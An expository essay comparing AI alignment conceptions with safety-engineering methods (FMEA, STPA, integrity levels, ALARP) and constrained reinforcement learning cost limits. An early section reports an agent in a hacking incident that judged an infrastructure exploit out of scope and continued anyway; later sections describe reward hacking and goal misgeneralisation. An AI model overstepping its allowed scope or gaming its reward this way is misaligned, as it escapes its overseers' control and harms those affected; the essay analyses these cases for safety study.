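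Whether an aligned system can do harm also depends on what "aligned" means. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) distinguishes between *misalignment* as departure from a target, such as the developer's intentions, and *misalignment* as behaviour that leads to harmful outcomes. If misalignment means harm, an aligned system is harmless by definition and Khlaaf's fourth step fails, but nobody can test for alignment until the consequences are known. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers eventually did society great harm, the system would have been misaligned from the start under this definition.

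Großmann prefers to set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. By that standard, an aligned system can still cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may cause none.

### When the system's own aims are the hazard

Alignment researchers have a reply to Khlaaf, whose lane-changing car does harm while doing what its makers asked. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes one such researcher, Richard Ngo, who worries about agents far more intelligent than people "which pursue goals that conflict with our own". An agent like that does harm because it pursues something its makers never asked for, so getting it to do what people intend removes the hazard itself.

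Großmann cites METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". It then noted that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same, and concluded that it should continue. METR called this a misalignment incident. An agent that kept to the intended scope would not have joined in.

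Khlaaf says that safety covers harm from the intent itself and harm from failed attempts to meet it. An agent with the wrong aim is one such failed attempt, so alignment is part of safety, as one safeguard among several. Some alignment researchers already see it that way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats alignment training as a means to safety and recommends monitoring and other controls as further layers of defence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes safety-critical engineering as its model and asks for evidence of what a system will not do, even under pressure, which makes the 0.1 percent of cases that went wrong more important than a benchmark score of 99.9 percent.

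Learning agents still differ from ordinary engineered components because an agent with a goal might look for a way round the backup sensor, which a cracked solder joint doesn't do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. This is slightly too strong, since Avižienis and colleagues include malicious faults, such as hostile code hidden in a program. But people introduce those faults deliberately, whereas a misaligned goal is unintended and the developers may not know that it exists.

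### A field or a method

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini mainly ask which research should count as AI safety. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on biased algorithms and privacy therefore qualifies, as does work on human extinction. They contrast this with a Catastrophic Conception, which covers only disasters caused by future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

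The Engineering Conception has to mean more than preventing harm, or it would be the same as the Safety Conception. It is therefore taken to restrict the field's methods to those of safety engineers, such as identifying, analysing and managing risks and hazards. This would exclude some people who are trying to prevent harm, such as a philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power, or a policy researcher who proposes licences for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

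They then imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. They argue that the community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent will prevent the most, because the other two rule out some good projects in advance. If work on catastrophes is the most valuable, that community will still rank it first.

This is persuasive about who belongs in the field, but it assumes that someone can estimate how much harm a project will prevent. That is hard, and a community might restrict its methods because it distrusts such estimates. The Safety Conception also doesn't settle what standard a finished product has to meet, which is Khlaaf's concern. A funder can support the philosopher and still require a hazard analysis before anyone puts a learned controller in a hospital.

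### Dobbe's charge

Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that an engineering approach would be too narrow. Dobbe, by contrast, finds AI safety too narrow because it has learned too little from engineers. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments. That report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The report's definition of a system includes models, interfaces and content filters but not the people who use them.

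Following Leveson, Dobbe holds that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and procedures, so even a reliable model can't be safe on its own. Accurate face recognition can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. But an AI weather forecast for pilots can be wrong fairly often without endangering anyone, because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that people should build something simpler for many critical jobs. Khlaaf reasons similarly from aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every use.

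The charge is partly fair. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* openly sets aside the social side of safety to keep its analysis focused. That is reasonable in one paper, but it becomes a problem if nearly every paper does it. Großmann adds that well-aligned systems can still do harm together, and cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who showed that organisations of AI agents can get better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned. Dobbe acknowledges that the glossary's definition also mentions malicious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and that the report recommends system safety methods, though not in its summary.

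But some dangers are present wherever a model is used. A model that readily explains how to make a pathogen raises the risk in almost every setting where people can question it, and its developer can't redesign all those settings. Changing the model may be the only way to reduce the risk in all of them. Fewer people would then learn to make the pathogen, whether we call the changed model more reliable, as Dobbe would, or safer, as the developer would.

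### Words, facts and choices

A dispute is merely verbal if the disagreement disappears when both sides stop using the disputed word. The disagreement over the swapped umbrella terms is verbal, since a glossary resolves it. The disagreements over whether a leaking chemical plant is "reliable" and whether a model by itself can be "safe" are also verbal, since they end once both sides say what they are measuring.

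Other disagreements remain because they are about what causes harm. Leveson says that accidents among parts that all work correctly are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, which accident records could support or refute. Khlaaf's dispute with alignment researchers depends on how much harm would remain if AI systems always did what their developers intended. Face recognition suggests that much would remain, but in the hacking incident the harm came from departing from what was intended. The answer probably changes as agents become more capable and act with less supervision, so evidence from today's systems may not settle it. Dobbe's complaint also raises the factual question of whether people prevent more harm by putting the same effort into the model or into its surroundings.

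Some disagreements are about values rather than words or facts. A warehouse owner can't determine by measurement how many injuries per million deliveries are acceptable. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term they borrow from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. Engineers can inform the answers, but the answers also depend on moral and political judgement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal partly raises this kind of question, because it is about who should get funding and a hearing from policymakers.

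## What counts as a failure, and how failures are foreseen

A warehouse owner can't decide how many injuries are acceptable until someone has worked out how the delivery vehicle might injure people. Engineers do this before anything goes wrong, by filling in a table. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly do it by putting penalties into the training program and by learning from failures in earlier projects.

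### Filling in an FMEA

The engineers' table is the FMEA. A team from several departments fills it in, ideally while the design can still change. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, break the work into seven steps:

1. List the functions of the system or part.
2. For each function, list the failure modes, which are the ways it can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
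4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. List the controls that would reveal the problem and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that almost nothing would reveal it.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest RPN.

For the delivery vehicle, suppose that the obstacle is a loaded shelf that could fall on somebody. Three rows of the table might look like this, with invented scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D):

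| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the shelf | An obstacle sensor stops reporting | Loose connector | Vehicle hits the shelf | 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 |
| Keep goods out of unsafe zones | The policy cuts through a zone | Penalty in the reward is too small | Slight risk to the goods | 3 | 7 | 8 | 168 |
| Turn in time | The vehicle slides wide | Simulator misstates the floor's friction | Vehicle hits the shelf | 10 | 5 | 7 | 350 |

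The dead sensor gets a 3 for detection because a self-test before each trip would usually find it. The friction mistake gets a 7 because every test in the same simulator would contain the same mistake.

### When a nuisance outranks a catastrophe

The zone shortcut has an RPN of 168 and the dead sensor 120, so a team working down the list would protect the goods from a slight risk before protecting people from a falling shelf. This can happen because easy detection lowers the RPN as much as low severity does.

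A deeper problem with the arithmetic is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, therefore calls the multiplication mathematically invalid, and *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The scale is also coarser than it looks, since multiplying three whole numbers from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different results.

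Practitioners knew about the danger and had a partial remedy. Quality Digest describes an older rule under which any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its RPN. That rule would cover the dead sensor but not a failure with a severity of 8.

In June 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA, the German carmakers' association, published a joint handbook. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023), suppliers to both markets previously had to use two different sets of scoring tables. The new handbook also replaced the RPN with an *action priority* of high, medium or low, which the team looks up in a table instead of calculating. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection.

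*Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) reproduces the table, which covers all 1,000 combinations of scores. Both ways of hitting the shelf get a high priority, and the zone shortcut gets a low one. The team has to improve its controls for a high-priority failure or explain in writing why they are adequate, but it may leave the controls for a low-priority failure unchanged.

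The change affects which failures get attention more than how many do. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared the new method with a rule that required action on every RPN of 100 or more. The number of actions stayed the same if companies acted on both high and medium priorities, and fell if they acted only on high ones.

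The handbook also favours preventing a failure over detecting it. Quality Digest illustrates this with a drill press whose operators sometimes misplaced the metal part. About $25 of wiring stopped the drill from running unless the part was in position, and the errors disappeared. But the action priority stayed high, because the wiring improved only the detection score. The priority is always low when the occurrence score is 1, even if severity and detection are both 10. An occurrence score of 1 means that the cause physically cannot produce the failure. A steel barrier around the shelf could earn the delivery vehicle that score, but more training of the policy could hardly do so.

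### Rewards, costs and known pathologies

A reinforcement learning researcher would handle the same three concerns inside the training program. The researcher could blank out sensors at random to prepare the policy for a dead sensor, and vary the friction from episode to episode to guard against a wrong friction value. The researcher would address the zone shortcut with a bigger penalty or a separate cost function with its own limit.

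The penalties work much like the severity column. The vehicle's developers were scoring severity when they set 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, and they used a scale on which multiplication makes sense. The researcher also doesn't have to guess at occurrence, because they can count failures over thousands of simulated episodes. The policy changes in response to the penalties, whereas somebody has to act on an FMEA before anything changes.

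Researchers also rely on a shared list of common failures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on them, intended as a field guide for diagnosing failed projects. The chapter covers hidden simulator bugs, overfitting to one simulator seed, and a mismatch between the reward and the measure people care about.

The best-known of these failures is reward hacking. Suppose a programmer rewards the delivery vehicle for every metre it moves closer to the goal but forgets to penalise it for moving away. The vehicle can then get a metre's reward each time it rolls back a metre and forward again. Arriving would end the episode and stop the rewards, so the best policy under this reward is to shuttle back and forth. A researcher who looked only at the score would think training had gone extremely well, while an engineer would count every trip as a failure because the vehicle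 never delivers anything.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the developers had always placed the goal just behind the obstacle. The policy might learn to find the obstacle and drive round it, which would earn full reward throughout training. In a warehouse where the goal is somewhere else, it would still steer skilfully round the obstacle but wouldn't head for the goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward has no error to correct, but more varied training layouts might help.

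### What each list leaves out

A cost function penalises only what its author thought to measure. If the cost counts collisions and steps in unsafe zones, the delivery vehicle could tip over its load by turning too sharply, or park in front of a fire door, without adding to it. The cost also doesn't record causes, so a collision caused by a dead sensor adds the same amount as one caused by a slippery floor, although the two need different repairs.

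The list of pathologies is better on causes, but it is about projects in general. A developer can use it as a reminder to look for reward hacking, but not to judge how badly a particular vehicle could hurt someone in a particular building. An FMEA addresses the particular vehicle, but Barsalou notes that it doesn't cover complicated failure modes that arise when several events happen together.

An FMEA also depends on parts with known functions. A connector carries a signal, so an engineer can ask what happens when it stops. Nobody can write down the function of a single weight in a neural network, because the network's abilities are spread over many weights. One practitioner whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore". The table above avoids the problem by treating the whole policy as one part, but the policy's failure modes then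 include every way a vehicle can misbehave, and the entry under "cause" is nearly always something about training.

This suggests analysing the training process. Car companies already distinguish a design FMEA, which covers the product, from a process FMEA, which covers the steps of making it. Collecting data, writing the reward, training and testing all have clear functions, even if the weights don't. Some of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed proposed breaking the work down this way. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a 2025 engineering paper, *Introducing the ML FMEA*, that applies process FMEA to machine learning pipelines for safety-critical uses.

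### Fault lists from real programs

Software researchers have meanwhile catalogued the mistakes that people make in practice in reinforcement learning programs. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) examined 761 forum posts and bug reports and found 27 faults specific to the field, which they sorted into 11 types. They then surveyed 19 developers and researchers. The type that most respondents considered serious was missing exploration, in which the agent tries only the actions it already rates highest. Sixty-three percent had encountered it and called it both major and hard to fix.

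Three respondents also mentioned problems with defining the task, including its reward function. Nikanjam and colleagues set these aside as "not directly related to faults". Three years later, *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) counted such problems as faults. Its 48 types of fault, drawn from 2,787 posts and other records, include a poorly designed reward and a reward that doesn't cover everything the agent might do.

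An engineer who follows Avižienis and colleagues would agree with the later list, since they also count an inadequate specification as a source of failure. But both lists are mainly about whether an agent learns well. Many of the 48 types are settings that the developer chose badly, such as how often to update a network, and the resulting harm is a lower score.

Thomas and colleagues applied the same priority when they used their list. They put known faults into training programs and checked whether a set of test situations could expose them, a technique called mutation testing. For each task and algorithm, they trained ten healthy agents. For each fault, they trained ten faulty agents with the same seeds, paired each with its healthy counterpart, and compared their successes and failures. They counted a fault as exposed if the difference was statistically significant in at least half the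 pairs. They discarded any pair in which the faulty agent failed less often than the healthy one. This rule suits a search for faults that hurt performance, but it would miss a faulty reward that made the vehicle arrive more often by passing closer to people.

Other researchers search for failures directly through fuzz testing, in which a program generates many varied situations and looks for ones that make the agent crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that some of these methods aim for a wide variety of crashes without checking whether the crashes are useful for retraining. It therefore also evaluates how well the crashes help to make agents more robust and to build safety monitors. Fuzz testing can find situations that no FMEA team would have imagined, but someone must first define what counts as a crash.

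### Random failures and systematic ones

Khlaaf's more basic objection to using FMEA for AI systems is that engineers developed it for hardware that fails at random. Radiation or wear may break one component but not the one next to it, so engineers can estimate a failure rate by measuring many copies. Software failures are systematic. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 describes a systematic failure as having a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design", the documentation or another relevant factor.

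A frozen policy, one no longer being trained, fails systematically in this sense. Suppose it clips an obstacle that is straight ahead, with the goal close behind it and an unsafe zone to the left. If the policy always picks its most probable action, it will clip the obstacle every time this arrangement occurs, and so will every copy of the policy.

The failures still look random to the owner, because the arrangements are random. Let f(x) equal 1 if the policy fails in situation x and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(x) be the probability of meeting that situation on a trip. The failure rate per trip is then

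p = Σ P(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all situations. Training fixes f, while the building and the way people use it determine P, the operational profile. If the bad arrangement comes up once in 1,000 trips in one warehouse and once in 20 trips in another, the same policy fails 50 times as often in the second warehouse. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random adds some chance of its own, and f(x) then becomes a probability between 0 and 1, but training still fixes it.

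The distinction matters most when engineers add a spare. If each of two sensors fails independently on one trip in 1,000, both fail on only one trip in a million. But two copies of the same policy that receive the same readings make the same mistakes, so if one copy fails on one trip in 1,000, the pair does too.

Khlaaf's conclusion that FMEA and similar hardware techniques are unsuitable for AI-based systems goes too far in one respect. Car companies routinely use FMEA on systematic faults, and Barsalou's examples of causes include two electronic components that a designer placed too close together and a welding machine set to the wrong current. An FMEA can list such causes without any theory of random failure. Khlaaf also argues, more convincingly, that FMEA can miss harm that emerges from the system as a whole because it targets defects in single components.

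### Harm without a malfunction

Engineers had run into that gap before learned controllers became common, and they have developed at least two remedies, one of which is a separate standard. ISO 26262 covers the hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction, but a driver-assistance system can also cause a crash while every part works as designed, for instance when low sun dazzles a camera that was never able to cope with it. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this second kind of hazard. It addresses limits in what a system can perceive or do, and misuse that the makers could reasonably foresee.

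The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the number of known hazardous situations by improving the design or restricting where people may use the vehicle, and they find unknown ones by testing. The standard covers hazards that a search for malfunctions would miss, such as the delivery vehicle whose sensors don't detect people. A frozen policy's mistakes also fit the standard well, since nothing in the policy has broken.

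The other remedy is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed. It starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control of a system, and not necessarily from a broken part. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They next draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. They then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

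- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's energy lasts 250 steps, whether it is moving or not, and a trip takes 180 steps. If a supervisor pauses the vehicle for 100 steps to let a forklift pass, that leaves enough energy for only 150 steps of driving. The vehicle stops 30 steps short of the goal, perhaps in front of a fire door.

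Every part has done what its designers specified, so an FMEA limited to broken parts could easily miss this. The analysts would find it under "lasts too long". They would then notice that the remaining energy is not among the policy's 48 readings and that the supervisor has no display of it, though adding one would be a cheap repair.

Bloomfield and Rushby think analysts often miss such accidents because they draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine learning system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities or rank the hazards, so a team with a limited budget needs another way to decide what to fix first.

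### How well the methods transfer

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who would have to use these methods. The practitioners worked at six companies, where they assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning products. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the practitioner for ten minutes.

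The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would add useful structure to improvised work. They found that FMEA took little account of the people around a system. STPA did this better, but fewer of them had seen anything like it before. Some doubted that they could score likelihood at all, and one said that nobody could tell whether a future risk was 10 or 90 percent likely. They also questioned how either method would work on a model with no defined application. A product manager said that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

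The interviews recorded first impressions several years ago. Only two of the 30 people interviewed were engineers, and none had expertise in safety engineering. The interviews show that practitioners were willing to try the methods, but they contain no evidence that the methods find hazards in learned systems.

Later work has mostly applied STPA to examples on paper. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) tries its framework on a hypothetical agent that monitors chats for bomb threats, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies run small pilots.

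Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, went further and analysed a trained policy. Their simulated drone delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from every obstacle. Since they couldn't draw a control structure inside a neural network, they divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They trained the policy on the whole mission for 20 million timesteps, then tested the phases separately and reported results for obstacle avoidance.

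The drone got past a single tree every time in still air and in a light breeze. It succeeded 95 percent of the time in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. It got past a cluster of three trees 90 percent of the time in still air. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to one entry in their STPA table, evasive action of the wrong strength.

In the easiest test, with still air and one tree, the drone succeeded on all 20 flights but came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. A researcher who counted only successes would have reported a perfect score. The reward had not enforced the required distance, so Senczyszyn and colleagues used the hazard analysis to add a penalty for coming too close.

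It is harder to accept their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles like those in training, because the policy broke their own separation rule even in still air. Twenty successes in 20 flights are also weak evidence, since a drone that failed on 13 percent of flights would still succeed 20 times in a row about 6 percent of the time. They acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every hazard and that people still have to interpret the results by hand. They planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds and with the new penalty but left those results for later work, so the study doesn't establish that the analysis made the drone safer.

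## When a learned controller is good enough

Deciding whether a drone or delivery vehicle is safe to deploy requires a limit on failures, and the same policy can meet one kind of limit but not another. Engineers usually set a tolerable failure rate. Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning limit the expected total penalty for unsafe behavior in an episode, while a smaller group allows no violations at all.

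### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

European and American aviation regulators call a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. They require each such condition in a large aeroplane to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as about one occurrence or fewer per billion flight hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The regulators allow less severe conditions to happen more often.

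Regulators derived the number from accident records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by the aircraft's own systems. That is one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them, which gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each failure.

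The target applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose 10,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. A single condition occurring exactly at the target rate would cause an accident about once in 33 years, but 100 such conditions would cause three accidents a year. The fleet is as safe as people expect only if most conditions occur much less often than the target allows.

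### Integrity levels

Outside aviation, engineers often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It sets targets for a safety function, such as stopping the delivery vehicle when somebody steps in front of it. The more a function has to reduce risk, the higher the *safety integrity level* it needs. Each level has two targets, because some functions act rarely and others act all the time:

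| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are consistent because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A function that faces one demand a year and fails once in 10,000 demands fails about once in 100 million hours.

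A figure for level 4 is therefore misleading unless its mode is given. A function that works 99.99 percent of the time is on the edge of level 4 if people need it once a year. If they need it ten times an hour, it fails once in 1,000 hours, which is 100 times too often even for level 1. The same applies to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent's unpredictable failures stop mattering at 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy, which runs from the bottom of level 3 to the top of level 4 in the per-demand column. But an agent that does ten tasks an hour with 99.999 percent accuracy makes a mistake every 10,000 hours, which is ten times too often for level 1 if every mistake is dangerous. Most mistakes aren't dangerous, so someone would first have to work out which ones are.

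A learned controller that steers around people all day belongs in the per-hour column. Meeting the figure in that column is not enough by itself, because engineers calculate these failure rates mainly for random hardware failures. For systematic faults, including software faults, the standard requires development methods that become stricter at each level.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, meeting a numerical target may not be enough. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of making a risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

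The British safety regulator divides risks into three bands. It treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable above about one in 1,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable below about one in a million. Most of the argument is about the middle band, where the owner has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions are no longer reasonably practicable.

Suppose 20 people work near the delivery vehicle, and each has a one in 50,000 chance per year of being killed by it. Over ten years, that is 0.004 expected deaths. A better scanner would halve the risk, preventing 0.002 expected deaths, which is worth £4,000 if preventing a death is worth £2 million. The owner should probably buy the scanner if it costs £6,000, even though that is more than the benefit is worth. The owner could refuse if it costs £600,000. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, so people can reasonably disagree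 about the cases in between.

### A budget for cost

Reinforcement learning researchers usually write their criterion into the training problem. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei wrote that a robot should never injure people while it explores. They also proposed constrained reinforcement learning, which limits an average, as a standard way to formulate the problem.

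The formulation is called a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds to the usual states, actions and rewards a cost function, which gives a number cₜ ≥ 0 at each timestep, and a cost limit d. For a policy π, the expected totals of reward and cost are

J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] and J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ]

and the task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The most common way to enforce the limit is to put a price on cost. A *Lagrangian* method trains the policy to maximise

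J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the measured cost with the limit and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

With a limit of 25 and a step size η of 0.01, a batch that averages 40 raises the penalty by 0.15, and one that averages 10 lowers it by the same amount. The delivery vehicle's developers fixed their penalty at 0.1 per step in an unsafe zone. A Lagrangian method would have found a penalty to match a chosen limit.

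The penalty weight changes only in response to what the policy has already done, so cost tends to swing above and below the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark in which the delivery vehicle was built, reports larger swings with a Lagrangian method than with constrained policy optimisation. A controller that also responds to how long the cost has been off target and how fast it is changing made the swings smaller.

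*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, works without a price. At each update it looks only at policies that behave much like the current one, πₖ, and solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d and D(πₖ, π) ≤ δ

where D measures how differently the two policies act and δ sets the size of this *trust region*. If no policy in the region meets the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the region allows.

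CPO is designed to stay close to the limit at every update, but it estimates both totals from samples and assumes they change linearly near the current policy, so its estimates can be wrong. In Ji and colleagues' published results, CPO finished above the limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks. The Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, did so on six.

An engineer would reject a policy that finished above its limit, but a benchmark researcher reports it alongside the others. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight algorithms on 24 combinations of task and difficulty. One algorithm earned the highest reward within the limit on eight combinations, more than any other, but it stayed within the limit on only 71 percent of them all. The Lagrangian version of PPO stayed within the limit on 96 percent but came first only twice.

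### Two policies with an average cost of 25

Ji and colleagues used a cost limit of 25, and Tomilin and colleagues still call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below the same limit. In the navigation tasks, an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, and each step spent touching a hazard typically adds 1 to the cost. The limit therefore allows a robot to spend about 2.5 percent of its time touching hazards.

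Suppose policy A has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 39 episodes out of 40 and 1,000 in the other, which it spends entirely in a hazard. B's average cost is 1,000/40 = 25, the same as A's, so both policies meet the constraint.

If the hazard is a warm patch of floor that slowly spoils the goods, policy A may be better, because no load stays there for long. If the hazard is a person, A injures somebody on every trip and B on one trip in 40, so nobody should deploy either. The expected cost can't distinguish these cases. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) also object that it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They propose measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

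Policy B is also hard to test. In 128 episodes, it would have about three bad ones on average. Its measured cost would be below 25 with three or fewer and above 25 with more, so B would pass about 60 percent of the time. About 4 percent of the time, the test would record no cost at all.

This affects how to interpret claims of safety. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe their algorithm as "maintaining safety at all times" while it learns. Their formal requirement is that the policy used in each episode has an expected cost of at most d. Policy B would meet that requirement in every episode, including the one it spends in a hazard.

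### From expected cost to violation probability

An engineer would rather know the violation probability p, the chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe event. The two quantities are related by

expected cost = p × (average cost of the episodes that contain a violation)

If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, the average cost of an episode with a violation is between 1 and 1,000. An expected cost of 25 is therefore compatible with any violation probability from 2.5 to 100 percent, and policies A and B are at the two ends of that range.

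A much lower limit does guarantee something. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the following argument in an appendix:

1. Let Uₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Without discounting, the expected cost is E[ΣUₜ], the expected number of unsafe steps.
2. The chance that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the chances for each step. This is the union bound.
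3. That sum is E[ΣUₜ]. If the expected cost is at most δ, the violation probability is therefore at most δ too.

To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1 percent in this way, a developer would need a cost limit of 0.01. The usual limit is 25, which is 2,500 times higher and gives no useful bound, because a probability can't exceed 1.

Discounting weakens the guarantee because a late violation adds little to the discounted cost. Mestres and colleagues calculate the factor by which it weakens. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common choice, and episodes of 1,000 steps, the factor is about 2,300. A guarantee of 1 percent then becomes one of 2,300 percent, which guarantees nothing. They also give a stricter constraint that restores the guarantee but requires a more cautious policy.

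The converse does not hold. Suppose a policy has a 1 percent probability of entering the hazard and stays there for all 1,000 steps whenever it does. It meets the 1 percent requirement, but its expected cost is 10, which is 1,000 times the limit of 0.01. Mestres and colleagues therefore call their condition sufficient and say that the two formulations are not equivalent.

The gap can be unlimited when costs accumulate for longer. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) use a survival probability that falls with each violation. Once it is close to zero, further violations can hardly reduce it. They show that even with two states and two actions, the survival probability can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without bound. A total suits costs that add up, such as fuel or exposure to a toxin, while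 survival suits a limit that matters at every moment, such as the force on a joint, so they don't conclude that one measure is always right.

### Training for zero violations

The difficulties mostly disappear if the limit on expected cost is zero. Costs can't be negative, so an expected cost of zero means the probability of a violation is zero too, with or without discounting. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that zero is the right target when a violation would be a catastrophe.

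Existing methods work poorly when the cost limit is zero. In a Lagrangian method, the penalty weight on cost can never decrease, because the measured cost is never below the limit. A weight that starts too low permits unsafe behaviour, and one that gets too high keeps the policy from doing anything useful. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) spends much of its time in recovery steps, which aim only to reduce cost and can train the wrong behaviour. For example, if the only way to the goal leads past a shelf that an untrained vehicle often hits, the quickest way to reduce cost may be to stay away from the shelf, so the vehicle never learns to pass it safely.

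Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, therefore requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the greatest cost reduction that the trust region allows (75 percent in their main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the best reward among policies with that cost, but the practical version relies on approximations.

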